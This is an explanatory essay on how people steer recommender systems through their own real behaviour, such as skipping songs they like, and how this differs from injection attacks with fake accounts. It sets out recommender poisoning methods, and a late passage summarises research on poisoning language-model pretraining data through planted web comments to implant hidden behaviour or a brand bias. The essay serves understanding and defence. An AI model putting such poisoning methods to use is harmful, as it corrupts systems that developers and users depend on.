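# How participants manipulate prediction-based systems through their own behaviour

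## How does a prediction-based system learn from the people who use it?

A prediction-based system is software that uses records of past behaviour to estimate what a person will do or want next, and acts on the estimate. A streaming service chooses the next song this way, an online shop chooses which products to display, and a ride-hailing company chooses which trip to offer to which driver. Recommender systems, the most familiar kind, pick a few items for each person from a catalogue far too large to browse. A system's participants are the people, firms or software agents whose use of it produces its data. Its operator is the company that runs it and decides how it learns.

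Since the data comes from use, participants have some influence over what the system learns. A participant who understands this can change how they act so that the system later makes different predictions about them or about other people. This is behavioural manipulation, meaning a real action chosen at least partly for its effect on what the model learns. Setting up fake accounts or inventing ratings does not count, because nobody actually used anything. Behavioural manipulation is often less bad than the name suggests, and much of it is people trying to get a music app to play them better music.

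### One skipped song

Suppose a streaming service plays a listener a jazz track, and she skips it after eight seconds. Before playing it, the service's software had scored the tracks in its catalogue for her. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of recommenders, each item *i* gets a score *R(u, i, t)*, which estimates how relevant it is to user *u* at time *t*, and the system shows the *k* items with the highest scores. A common way to produce such scores is to represent people and items as points in the same abstract space, so that closeness predicts liking. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) uses this as its basic picture of a recommender. The list of coordinates for a person or an item is called its embedding.

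When a listener skips a jazz track, the software logs the skip and revises its estimate of her taste. Jazz tracks now score lower for her, so the software plays something else next and logs her reaction to that too. Spotify's public account of how its recommendations work (updated in March 2026) lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions that shape a listener's "taste profile", Spotify's term for its interpretation of what someone likes.

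*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) defines the feedback loop as a cycle in which users' choices shape the data that operators use to train recommenders, and the trained models influence users' later choices. The loop has effects even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the paper's simulated online shop, where recommenders were periodically retrained on purchases, individual customers bought a wider range of products, while overall demand generally became more concentrated on a small set of them.

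How far should one skip move the estimate? Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model the revision with Bayes' rule, which has the advantage that one can do it by hand. The platform holds several candidate descriptions of the user. Each candidate gives a probability for every possible response to every possible recommendation. When a response arrives, the platform applies the rule

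new probability of a candidate = (old probability × probability of the response under that candidate) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates).

Suppose a platform is estimating whether a listener is a jazz fan or indifferent to jazz. In this invented example, a jazz fan would skip a given track 20% of the time, and an indifferent listener would skip it 60% of the time. If the platform starts at 50–50, one skip raises the probability that the listener is indifferent to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 75%. A second skip of a similar track raises it to 90%, and a third to about 96%. Commercial recommenders fit large neural networks instead of doing this calculation, but it is a reasonable guide to how repeated skips change an estimate.

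### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is information that people give deliberately to express a preference, such as a star rating, a "like" or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is what the operator infers from ordinary use, such as watching time, clicks, purchases and skips. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a trade-off between clarity and quantity. A rating is a clear signal, but most people do not rate things. Implicit feedback accumulates with every session but is hard to interpret. A click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and someone who never played a song may never have come across it.

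Skips can be ambiguous as implicit feedback, but they are still useful. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) trained models on data from Pandora, a music service that records thumbs-up, thumbs-down and skips separately, and compared the embeddings the models learned for each. On a scale where 1 means the embeddings point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated, skips had a similarity of 0.82 to thumbs-down and 0.16 to thumbs-up. So a skip is mostly a mild dislike, though a listener may well give a song a thumbs-up and later skip it because the service plays it too often. Training on skips also has roughly the effect a listener would expect. *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning* (2024) found that it moved skipped tracks down the ranking in all but one combination of model and dataset.

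The boundary between explicit and implicit feedback is less firm than the definitions suggest. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). They count a "like" as implicit feedback, since people often like a post just because they appreciate it. They also add a category of "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary actions that someone performs in order to influence the feed. For example, someone might swipe quickly past a video so that the app will offer fewer like it, and this can leave exactly the same entry in the log as swiping past out of boredom.

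To some extent, operators now ask people what they want. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spotify system that writes a prose summary of each listener's taste and accepts notes such as "more jazz". Behaviour still provides most of the information, and the summaries themselves come largely from listening records. In a test of predicting which tracks people would play later, embeddings built from behaviour scored 0.956 on a ranking measure whose maximum is 1, the prose summaries scored 0.937, and the two together scored 0.962. In offline tests, the written request "no electronic music" moved recommendations *towards* electronic music, because the text embedding captured the topic but missed the "no". Listeners who want less of something therefore still have good reason to skip it when it plays.

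### New listeners, and the model everyone shares

When someone has just signed up, the system has no log to learn from. This begins the cold start, the early phase in which the operator has little data on a user and shows varied items to find out what they like. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a recommender has to take active steps to reduce its uncertainty, by exploring or by asking. Fazelnia, Koh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* that Spotify asks new listeners to pick favourite artists and languages, and that the system turns these picks into the same kind of embedding that established listeners have. For the many newcomers who do not finish this step, the system uses demographic and other fixed information instead. The method was more accurate than a baseline of popular tracks at predicting what newcomers would play in their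 first four hours, by about 26% for those who had completed the step and about 25% for those who had not. The system uses the picks alongside actual listening for a few months, then stops using them.

Early actions change the system's estimate more than later ones. In the worked example, the listener's first skip moved the estimate by 25 percentage points and her third by about six. A person who wants to influence a profile will usually find it easiest at the start.

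The same description of Spotify's system shows that it learns in two different ways, by updating listeners' profiles and by retraining the model that produces them. The model compresses what the company holds on a listener (the tracks played over the past week, month and six months, the country of registration, devices, activity) into a profile, which is a list of 120 numbers. To update a profile, Spotify runs new listening data through the unchanged model to get a new list. It does this once a day for more than 600 million users, and several times a day for active ones. Retraining changes the model itself, and so changes how everybody's listening is converted into numbers. In 2024 Spotify retrained the model once every few months, and each time the systems that relied on the numbers had to be retrained as well.

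A skip can therefore alter the listener's own recommendations the same day. Corrections typed into Spotify's *Taste Profile*, a trial feature, work even faster, refreshing the listener's home page within minutes. A skip takes longer to affect other people, because it enters the training data with the records of hundreds of millions of others and can change their recommendations only if the pooled data shifts. Popular behaviour can affect others more quickly. Spotify states that when many users interact with a particular search result, it is likely to recommend that result to others who search for similar things. Anyone who wants to change what strangers hear will therefore generally need other listeners to act the same way.

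### What the operator assumes

In the jazz example, the 20% and the 60% depended only on the type of listener and the track. This follows the exogeneity assumption, which says that how a person reacts to an item depends on the person and the item, and not on the algorithm that selected it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual working assumption of recommendation algorithms. Suppose the listener is a jazz fan who skipped the track because she was afraid of hearing nothing but jazz for a month. The platform's calculation is the same, so it still puts the chance that she is indifferent to jazz at 75%.

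Operators still have sensible reasons to assume exogeneity, meaning that people would behave the same way under any algorithm. The assumption lets them infer people's tastes directly from the log. If a viewer would have skipped a YouTube video whichever algorithm had recommended it, the skip is evidence about the video, and YouTube can adjust what it shows next. The assumption also lets operators train or test a new algorithm on records gathered under the current one. Without it, they would have to work out why somebody skipped, which the log doesn't record.

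The exogeneity assumption can hold even when people's behaviour doesn't reflect their taste. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer at the company explains that its systems had treated everything a listener streamed as "representative" of that listener's taste. This generally worked, but it failed for people who played sleep music, put on songs for their children or shared an account. More than 30% of the engineer's own listening was sleep music, and the weekly recommendations filled up with sleepy piano music. A parent who plays the theme from a children's cartoon twenty times would do so under any algorithm. The operator may misjudge the parent's taste, but the parent is not responding to the recommender. The jazz fan is responding to it, and might stop skipping if the algorithm changed.

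### Looking ahead

A myopic participant picks the action that is best now and ignores its effect on later predictions, while a forward-looking participant takes that effect into account. Much of the literature calls them "naive" and "strategic". In the model of Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, a user receives recommendation *Z* at each step, responds with behaviour *B*, and gets a payoff *U(Z, B)*. The myopic user maximises *U* at the current step. The forward-looking user chooses a way of responding that maximises the expected sum of payoffs over a horizon of *T* steps, taking into account that each response changes later recommendations. When *T* = 1, there are no later recommendations to influence, so the two users behave identically.

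A forward-looking user acts on her belief about the algorithm, which may be wrong. In an example from the same authors, a user enjoys a cat video but does not want a feed full of cats. If she believes the platform tracks viewing time, she stops the video early. If she believes it tracks only likes, she watches to the end but does not click like. The operator receives different data in the two cases, although her taste is the same.

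People may also care less about a benefit the further off it is. The standard way to represent this is with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the benefit's value once for each step until it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a song worth 10 units of enjoyment now is worth 9 if it comes one step later and about 7.3 if it comes three steps later. With a factor of 0.5, the song three steps away is worth only 1.25. With a factor of 0, future songs are worth nothing now, so the participant is myopic.

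Cen, Ilyas and Mądry model a forward-looking user who maximises long-run payoff without discounting the future. They argue that people think about how platforms use their data without much regard for when the consequences arrive, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a measured result. The assumption matters because an operator can wait before using new data, which makes planning less attractive to users who discount the future but has no effect on users who care only about the long run.

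Models of how users and platforms interact differ in who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and chooses the best response. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry treat the platform as the leader. It declares how it will generate recommendations, and the user, who fully knows the method, then decides how to behave. The three researchers concede that full knowledge is a strong assumption, and no real listener has it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) reverses the order. Here the user commits to a pattern of engagement, and the algorithm observes it over repeated interactions and adapts to it.

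Each version describes some real situations. When an operator launches a new system, millions of people have to adjust to something they cannot change. But within one person's feed, the algorithm often adjusts to the person, and a listener with firm habits can lead it. To lead, she has to keep to her commitment. If she resolves to skip every true-crime podcast but gives in on Friday nights, she has committed to a different strategy from the one she intended.

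None of this takes technical knowledge. In a survey that followed their music experiment, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked people whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. One respondent sometimes liked a song but didn't press the thumbs-up button, because "I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos". The respondent might like only one type of song by an artist and did not want the rest. Withholding the thumbs-up doesn't make the song less enjoyable, but the operator receives only a play with no thumbs-up, just as it would from a listener who found the song merely tolerable.

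## How does acting on the system differ from feeding it fake data?

A listener who enjoys a song but withholds her thumbs-up leaves a misleading but accurate record, since she did play the song and didn't press the button. If a record label instead registers fifty accounts under invented names and has each of them "like" its new single, the operator also ends up with a wrong estimate, but the records describe fifty people who don't exist. Security researchers have studied the label's method for about two decades, so its definition is more settled than that of the listener's method.

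### Injection attacks

An injection attack, also called data poisoning or shilling, adds fabricated accounts, ratings or events to the data a model learns from. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) sets out the usual threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker creates fake user profiles, gives each one a chosen history, and gets them into the data before the operator trains the model. A push attack tries to get a target item recommended to more people, and a nuke attack tries to get it recommended to fewer. Some attackers have no target item and want to make all the recommendations worse.

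*Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) limits the attacker to at most *H* fake users, each giving at most *B* ratings. The attacker tries to get the target items into the top *k* recommendations of certain real users. With 100 accounts and 30 ratings per account, for instance, the attacker can submit up to 3,000 false ratings.

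Many recommenders find people with similar histories and recommend to each what the others liked. A fake user who has rated only one blender resembles nobody, and so has little effect on what anybody sees. Attackers therefore also rate products other than the target, which *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) calls filler items. In an early method that Tang and colleagues attribute to Lam and Riedl, each fake user gave the target a high rating and gave random items average ratings. Burke and colleagues later replaced the random items with popular ones so that the fake users would resemble more real people.

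Newer attacks calculate the fake histories. Let *X* be the real data and *X̂* the fake data. The attacker solves

choose *X̂* to minimise *L*<sub>adv</sub>(*θ\**), where *θ\** is the *θ* that minimises *L*<sub>train</sub>(*X*, *θ*) + *L*<sub>train</sub>(*X̂*, *θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *θ\** for the parameters that training on the real and fake data together would produce. The training loss *L*<sub>train</sub> measures how badly the model fits the data. The attacker's loss *L*<sub>adv</sub> is low when the model scores the target item above other items for real users. One optimisation problem is nested inside another, because the attacker can't judge a set of fake histories without working out what model would result from it. Trying every set is impractical, since even two fake users and twenty items allow 2<sup>40</sup> combinations of clicks, more than a trillion.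 Attackers therefore train a stand-in model, adjust the fake histories step by step until it scores the target item above others, and hope that the operator's model is similar enough to do the same.

To do this, the attacker has to know something about the real data. Tang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the data is public, as Amazon's ratings are. *Spattack* (2025) argues that several earlier attacks require all or much of the interaction history, which is often unrealistic because such data tends to be sparse, scattered or private. The usual threat model is therefore closer to a worst case for the operator than to a description of the typical attacker.

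An attacker can also tamper with the histories of real users, which *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) calls profile pollution and treats as a separate attack. Tang and colleagues leave it out of their study because it would require breaking into other people's accounts. According to *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), injection happens at "training time" and produces a worse model, while profile pollution happens at "testing time" and gives an unchanged model the wrong history.

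### Behavioural manipulation

Behavioural manipulation has two conditions. The participant must really take the action, and must choose it at least partly for its effect on what the model learns.

A manipulator who acts on the system is limited to actions that a real participant can take. In the model that Cen and colleagues use, the user picks each response from a fixed set, such as "listen for 5 seconds and click like" or "listen for 50 seconds and click dislike", and a manipulator picks from the same set. Every record she leaves therefore accurately describes something she did, such as skipping after eight seconds.

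Part of the reason for the action has to be its effect on what the system learns. A rough test is whether the participant would have done the same if the service had recorded nothing. Somebody who skips a song because she can't stand it would have skipped it anyway, while the jazz fan who feared a month of jazz would have let the track play. The test is harder when people have several reasons at once. Somebody might "heart" a TikTok video because she likes its creator and also wants to see more of their work, and the words "at least partly" are there to include her.

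The operator's data is like a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. An injection attack adds rows for fake users, whereas a manipulator normally has one row, her own, and can fill it in only by using the service.

### Limits, costs and reach

These two methods have different limits. An injection attacker can create as many accounts as the budget allows, but they have to pass for real ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that defenders can easily detect fake users who differ a lot from normal ones, so the attacker can't always give them the history that would work best. A manipulator easily passes for a real person but has only one person's time and attention.

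The two methods also differ in what the manipulator gives up. An injection attack costs money and takes effort, since somebody has to register the accounts and keep them from looking suspicious, but the fake users have no enjoyment to lose. The return can be large. Tang and colleagues cite a report that each extra star in a product's rating can raise the seller's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. A participant who manipulates the system through her own behaviour usually gives up some enjoyment in the short term, for example by skipping a song she would have liked to hear. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better the later recommendations are. Sometimes she can manipulate the system without giving up anything. Cen and colleagues note that once somebody has listened to a song for 50 seconds, clicking "like" or "dislike" may make no difference to how much she enjoyed it.

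The largest practical difference is whose recommendations change. An injection attack targets other people's recommendations, because nobody sees what the system recommends to a fake user. Tang and colleagues therefore count only real users in their formula for an attack's success. A manipulator usually wants to change her own recommendations, and she has little power over anybody else's. If a crude recommender ranks blenders by average rating, and one blender has 40 ratings that average 3.0, twenty fake accounts giving it five stars each would raise its average to about 3.67. One real buyer who gives it five stars to improve its ranking would raise the average to about 3.05.

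The distinction matters most to an operator trying to detect manipulation. Crude fake users are easy to find because, as Tang and colleagues note, their histories are highly correlated and sometimes form clusters. More careful ones are harder to find. Lai and colleagues studied GraphRfi, a recommender that estimates the probability that each user is genuine and gives less weight to the ratings of doubtful users. It learns this from accounts already labelled as fake or normal, and correct labels are very hard to get. When fake users were labelled "normal", GraphRfi gave them large weights and the attack succeeded.

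An account is either fake or real, so a better detector of fake accounts will classify more of them correctly. But even a perfect one would miss people who manipulate the system through their own behaviour, since they are real users. To catch them, the operator would have to identify each user's motive, which can change from one song to the next. Cen and colleagues say that platforms have no easy way to separate a user's opinion of the content from her attempt to influence the algorithm. A detector might still notice unusual behaviour, but a parent who plays the same cartoon theme twenty times also behaves unusually, without trying to influence the algorithm.

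### Has anyone lied?

Someone who registers a fake account lies about who is using the service. It is less clear whether someone who manipulates the system through their own behaviour is lying about anything. Economists have argued over much the same question about stock markets.

Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, showed that a speculator can profit without trading on inside information or releasing false information, both of which were already illegal. He can do it just by buying and selling shares, even with no special knowledge, if other investors think he might know something. When they see a large purchase, they can't tell whether the buyer has good news about the company or is bluffing, and they raise their estimate of the shares' value in case it's the former. Without this effect, he would be expected to buy high and sell low, because buying pushes the price up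 and selling pushes it down. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unraveling problem.

The same uncertainty protects a listener who skips a song she likes. Her skip changes her recommendations because most skips are sincere and the operator can't pick out hers. If everybody skipped for strategic reasons, the operator would learn much less about taste from each skip, and a sensible operator would give skips less weight.

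Some evidence suggests that manipulators can get around the unraveling problem in practice. Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from US Securities and Exchange Commission litigation releases between 1990 and 2001. They found that prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, and fell after the manipulation ended. But most of the cases involved rumours, wash sales (in which a trader in effect sells to himself) or similar tricks, so they are weak evidence about manipulation by ordinary trades alone. The sample also excludes manipulators the Commission didn't catch.

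Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012) argue in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* that a real trade can be deceptive, and they call a trade meant to lose money a "transactional fraud". Other traders assume that nobody knowingly pays more for something than it is worth to them, so a deliberate overpayment misleads them about its value. One of their examples is Anthony DiPlacido, a New York floor broker whom US regulators accused of manipulating electricity futures in 1998. He paid more than he needed to at the end of trading to raise the closing price, which determined the value of other contracts his client held. Although the purchases were real, a federal court upheld the finding against him in 2009.

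Their argument is convincing for markets, where a price is useful to everybody because people generally trade on what they believe. It is less convincing for a skipped song. The operator chose to treat skips as evidence of taste, but a listener who presses "next" isn't asserting anything and never agreed to supply that evidence. A star rating is closer to an assertion, because the site has asked for the shopper's opinion. If she thinks a blender deserves three stars and gives it five to raise the average, the site accurately records what she did, but she has told other shoppers something she doesn't believe. Behavioural manipulation can therefore involve lying, though this is much easier with explicit feedback, such as ratings, than with implicit feedback, such as skips.

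Ledgerwood and Carpenter also admit that intent is very hard to prove from trading records alone. People make losing trades for reasons ranging from needing cash quickly to stupidity, and a trader can nearly always offer an innocent explanation. Regulators can sometimes obtain emails or recorded phone calls, but a music service has much less evidence of why somebody skipped a song.

### Changing the input without changing the model

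People also adjust their behaviour to suit a predictive system without trying to teach it anything. Suppose a bank's model approves loans for applicants whose credit-card debt is below a certain level. An applicant borrows from her sister, pays down her card the week before she applies, and gets the loan. Researchers study this under the name of strategic classification. In a standard version, the applicant starts with features *x* (her debts, income and so on) and changes them to the features *x′* that maximise

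*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

where *f*(*x′*) is the value to her of the bank's decision and *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of the change. If the loan is worth £500 to her and the rearrangement costs her £40, she goes ahead. The bank's model needn't learn anything new for this to work.

Cen and colleagues distinguish their subject from strategic classification, which originally assumed that people want a favourable decision whether or not it is the right one. A listener usually wants the right one, since she has to hear the music. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) later extended the theory to people who want a correct decision. The remaining difference is that a streaming service uses each response as data for the next recommendation, and the listener knows it, whereas a bank makes a single decision.

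One can tell the two apart by asking what would still work if the operator stopped learning and stopped updating individual profiles. Paying down the card would work as well as before, but skipping a song one likes would become pointless.

Some cases are harder to classify. Spotify updates a listener's profile daily by running her recent plays through an unchanged model, so a person who plays Bach all week has arguably changed her features, much as the borrower did. It still makes sense to call this behavioural manipulation if she did it to influence her recommendations, because Spotify stores what it has inferred about her and uses it again. If the bank later retrains its model on this year's applicants, the borrowed money will also affect how it treats next year's applicants. But the borrower was only trying to get a loan, so she hasn't manipulated what the model learns in the sense used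 here.

### When is manipulation adversarial?

Papers on injection attacks routinely call them adversarial, and the word fits because the attacker typically benefits at somebody else's expense. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two typical attackers. Competitors of a platform may want to make all its recommendations worse, and sellers may want to promote or demote particular products.

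Behavioural manipulation has no such typical purpose. Three users of a music service, for example, might manipulate it for different reasons. One skips some piano music she quite likes so that sleep tracks don't take over her feed. Another is angry with the company and plays random tracks all night to make its data less useful. The third is a guitarist who starts each of a rival's songs and skips it after a few seconds, hoping the service will recommend the rival less. Their plays and skips are all real, and the log might not show which users meant harm.

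It would be odd to call the woman with the piano music an adversary, because she and the operator both want her to hear things she likes. Cen and colleagues describe such behaviour as an attempt to help the algorithm learn the user's preferences. Boutilier and colleagues expect users and content providers to be generally "self-interested", with providers more strategic than users. "Self-interested" is a better default description than "adversarial", though "adversarial" does suit the angry subscriber and the guitarist.

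A person's intent does not determine whether she does harm. The guitarist is trying to carry out a nuke attack by hand, but with one account he will probably achieve very little. The woman with the piano music means well, but if many people do the same, the operator may wrongly conclude that listeners dislike piano music. Cen and colleagues warn that this behaviour can mislead platforms that ignore it, harming both the platforms and their users.

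Some participants mean the operator no harm but still want something it would rather not give them. A shopper might leave a coat in her online basket for a week because she thinks the shop's software will learn to offer her a discount. If it does, she gains roughly what the shop loses. Their interests are opposed, so "adversarial" is accurate in the economist's sense, although few people would think she had done anything wrong.

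### Borderline cases

The definitions are easy to apply to a skipped song or an invented user, but harder to apply when real people follow someone else's instructions or real devices send signals nobody would have predicted.

Suppose a seller pays 500 people to search for her kettle, click on it and spend a minute on the page. The people and their clicks are real, so this strictly meets the definition of behavioural manipulation. In most practical respects, though, it is a push attack, because the seller has a budget and wants to change what strangers see, and the people she hires don't care what happens to their own recommendations. Wang and colleagues' formal definition would cover it, since it refers to malicious users whom the attacker controls and doesn't require them to be fake. If the seller also has them "buy" the kettle and then secretly refunds them, this becomes injection, because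 the record describes a sale that never really took place. Wash trades do much the same in stock markets by creating the appearance of trading volume.

A second account can be more innocent. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, several people said they kept multiple accounts for different "moods". The operator may count one listener as two, but she really listens to everything on both accounts, and each gives a fair picture of what she wants to hear in that mood. This is a mild and rather helpful form of behavioural manipulation. Using the extra account to vote twice for the same song would be closer to injection, because the number of people would then matter.

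Suppose a browser extension silently clicks every advertisement on every page its owner visits, so that advertisers can't work out what interests her. This is injection, because the record is supposed to describe what a person chose to click, and she never saw most of the advertisements. The clicks are fabricated events, even though the owner and her account are real, the advertiser's server did receive the clicks, and there is no product to promote. This resembles profile pollution, except that she is doing it to her own profile. A software agent that opens advertisements to compare prices for her would be different, because it is using them to shop.

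A stunt by the artist Simon Weckert in Berlin is harder to classify. He put 99 second-hand phones in a handcart and pulled it through the streets with Google Maps open on each phone. *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020) describes how a street turned from green to red on the map, and how the app could send drivers another way to avoid a traffic jam that didn't exist. Weckert told Vice that the diverted cars might cause a real jam somewhere else (*This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps Using a Red Wagon*).

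No individual record was false, since each phone really was in that street, moving at walking pace. The mistake was to infer that 99 slow phones meant 99 slow vehicles. Google's good-humoured reply, which Digital Trends printed, treated this as a gap in its ability to recognise vehicles, saying that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". This makes the stunt look like behavioural manipulation, since anybody can walk slowly down a street with a phone.

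It worked, however, because there were so many phones. Android Authority reports that Weckert used 99 Google accounts and 99 SIM cards, and that somebody else reproduced the effect with as few as 20 phones. With one phone, Weckert would have been an ordinary pedestrian. The other 98 accounts stood for travellers who weren't there, and fake users affect a recommender in the same way. On balance, the handcart was an injection attack, even though all its measurements were accurate. Checking whether each record is true isn't enough, because a set of true records can still give a wrong count of the people behind them.

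The last case concerns language models, which first learn from enormous collections of web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether somebody could influence a future model by posting comments on other people's websites. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, instead of posting on live sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones, then put the pages through the extraction and filtering steps that developers use to prepare training data.

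Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the planted comments on such pages survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters, so an attempt on a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Earlier research had found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. To get that many in, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They also trained small models on data containing planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' preferences shifted towards the favoured company. Later training as a chat assistant removed much of the shift, especially in the larger models.

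Graf and colleagues call this injection, and they are right about the attack they describe, in which software posts hundreds of thousands of comments. But unlike a fake rating, a comment really is on the page, and nothing guarantees that a different person sincerely wrote each part of a collection of web text. Suppose a retired engineer posts one comment under her own name, giving her honest opinion of Airbus, partly because she hopes future language models will learn from it. She has fabricated nothing, and her hope of influencing the models is the motive that defines behavioural manipulation. The only difficulty is calling her a participant, since she was using a website and may never have used the language model.

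## When is it worth giving up something now to change later recommendations?

A listener who skips a song she likes gives up a little enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. As with any investment, whether this is worthwhile depends on how the expected gain compares with what she gives up.

### The break-even condition

Cen and colleagues write myopic and forward-looking behaviour as two policies, meaning rules for how a user responds to each recommendation. With *Z<sub>t</sub>* for the recommendation at step *t*, *B* for the response and *U* for the payoff, as before, the myopic policy is

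*π*<sub>myopic</sub>(*Z<sub>t</sub>*) = the *B* that maximises *U*(*Z<sub>t</sub>*, *B*),

and the forward-looking policy is

*π*<sub>forward</sub> = the *π* that maximises E[*U*(*Z*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*(*Z*<sub>2</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U*(*Z<sub>T</sub>*, *B<sub>T</sub>*)].

E is the expected value, given what the user believes about the algorithm. The forward-looking policy is harder to work out because each response affects which songs come next, so she has to consider the whole sequence.

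These formulas give each recommendation a payoff that doesn't depend on earlier recommendations, so they don't account for a jazz fan who would enjoy any single jazz track but not thirty in a row. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a payoff that depends on the sequence. A simpler fix is to give similar songs a lower average value, as the example below does.

To judge a single action, the listener can compare her prospects with and without it. Let *c* be the short-term cost, *g<sub>k</sub>* the amount by which the action improves the *k*-th later recommendation, and *γ* her discount factor. The action is worthwhile if

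*c* < *γg*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*g*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*³*g*<sub>3</sub> + …

Cen and colleagues' forward-looking user doesn't discount, so her *γ* is 1 and the sum stops at step *T*. If the improvement stays at *g* forever, the right-hand side equals *gγ*/(1 − *γ*), and the condition simplifies to *γ* > *c*/(*c* + *g*).

### A song worth skipping

Suppose a listener loves one song by a singer but finds most of the singer's other work dull. Hearing the song is worth 1 to her, so she gives up 1 by skipping it. If she plays it, the share of similar songs in her later recommendations rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Similar songs are worth 0.4 each to her, and other songs 0.7.

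After playing the song, she can expect an average of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 from each later recommendation. After skipping it, she can expect 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.64. Skipping therefore gains her 0.09 per recommendation. Without discounting, eleven recommendations gain her 0.99, slightly less than what she gave up by skipping, so she needs at least twelve for a net gain. If she discounts and the effect is permanent, she should skip when her discount factor is above 1/1.09, or about 0.917.

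Twelve songs take less than an hour, and a discount factor of 0.917 per song is very low by everyday standards. At that rate, a song eight places ahead is worth only half as much to her as the same song now. Few people are that impatient about the next half-hour, so on these numbers most listeners should skip, although the answer is sensitive to the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Later recommendations needed for the skip to pay |
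|---|---|
| None (no discounting, permanent effect) | 12 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 18 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | It never pays |
| She thinks there is only a 50% chance that skipping will work | 23 |
| The effect shrinks by 10% with each recommendation | It never pays |
| Another song, worth 0.64 on average, starts at once in place of the skipped one | 5 |

The shrinking effect is probably the most important of these in practice. If the improvement starts at 0.09 and falls by a tenth each time, it adds up to only 0.9 however long she listens, so even a perfectly patient listener should play the song. Real services keep learning, so one skip soon becomes a small part of a long record. Spotify's listener profiles, for instance, cover months of listening, so the influence of a single evening should fade. A listener may therefore have to repeat the sacrifice to keep the benefit.

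The last row of the table works in her favour. A streaming service plays another song as soon as she presses "next", so she loses only the difference between how much she enjoys the song she loves and how much she enjoys an average one.

### Costs that keep coming back

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry model users who care only about the long run. Skipping one song doesn't matter to such a user, because the loss is negligible when spread over an endless series of recommendations. Only losses that recur can deter her. The researchers therefore include a penalty for effort, equal to a constant *λ* multiplied by the difference between how she responds and how a myopic user would. If a myopic user would certainly click on a film and she certainly won't, the difference is 1 and the penalty is *λ*. If she would click half the time, the penalty is half of *λ*.

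In the main example, a film service assumes that each user clicks on only horror, only comedy, or both. One user likes horror and occasionally enjoys a comedy. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the service concludes that she likes both and recommends them in equal numbers, because even one click on a comedy rules out "horror only". If she ignores every comedy, 99% of her recommendations are horror films.

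Suppose she enjoys 80% of horror films and 10% of comedies (the numbers are invented). If she clicks on everything she enjoys, she gets 0.45 enjoyable films per recommendation. If she clicks only on horror, she gets about 0.79. Once the service classifies her as "horror only", it shows her a comedy she would have enjoyed about once in a thousand recommendations. She still has to skip every comedy, but she rarely sees one, so she gives up less as the manipulation succeeds. A real service would react less to one stray click, so she would not need to be as careful.

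The user in this example benefits because her taste doesn't fit the service's categories, and manipulation of this kind is most useful to people like her. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that if everything she enjoyed fell within one category, she could do no better than click on what she liked. She also wouldn't gain if she enjoyed the same proportion of each category, because seeing more horror and less comedy would then leave her no better off.

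### What participants give up

Lost enjoyment is the most familiar cost. The listener misses a song, and the horror fan misses a comedy.

Other tactics take time and effort. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, several people said they used their browser's "Incognito" mode for some things to avoid affecting their recommendations. They enjoy the same videos but have to open another window. Boutilier and colleagues expect most users not to behave strategically, and they mention the "cognitive effort" that manipulating a recommender takes. When the gain is 0.09 of a song per recommendation, working out what the service tracks can easily take more effort than it is worth. But a listener has to work this out only once. Once she decides that skipping is effective, she can apply the rule to thousands of songs without much thought, so heavy users have more reason than occasional ones to learn how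 a system works.

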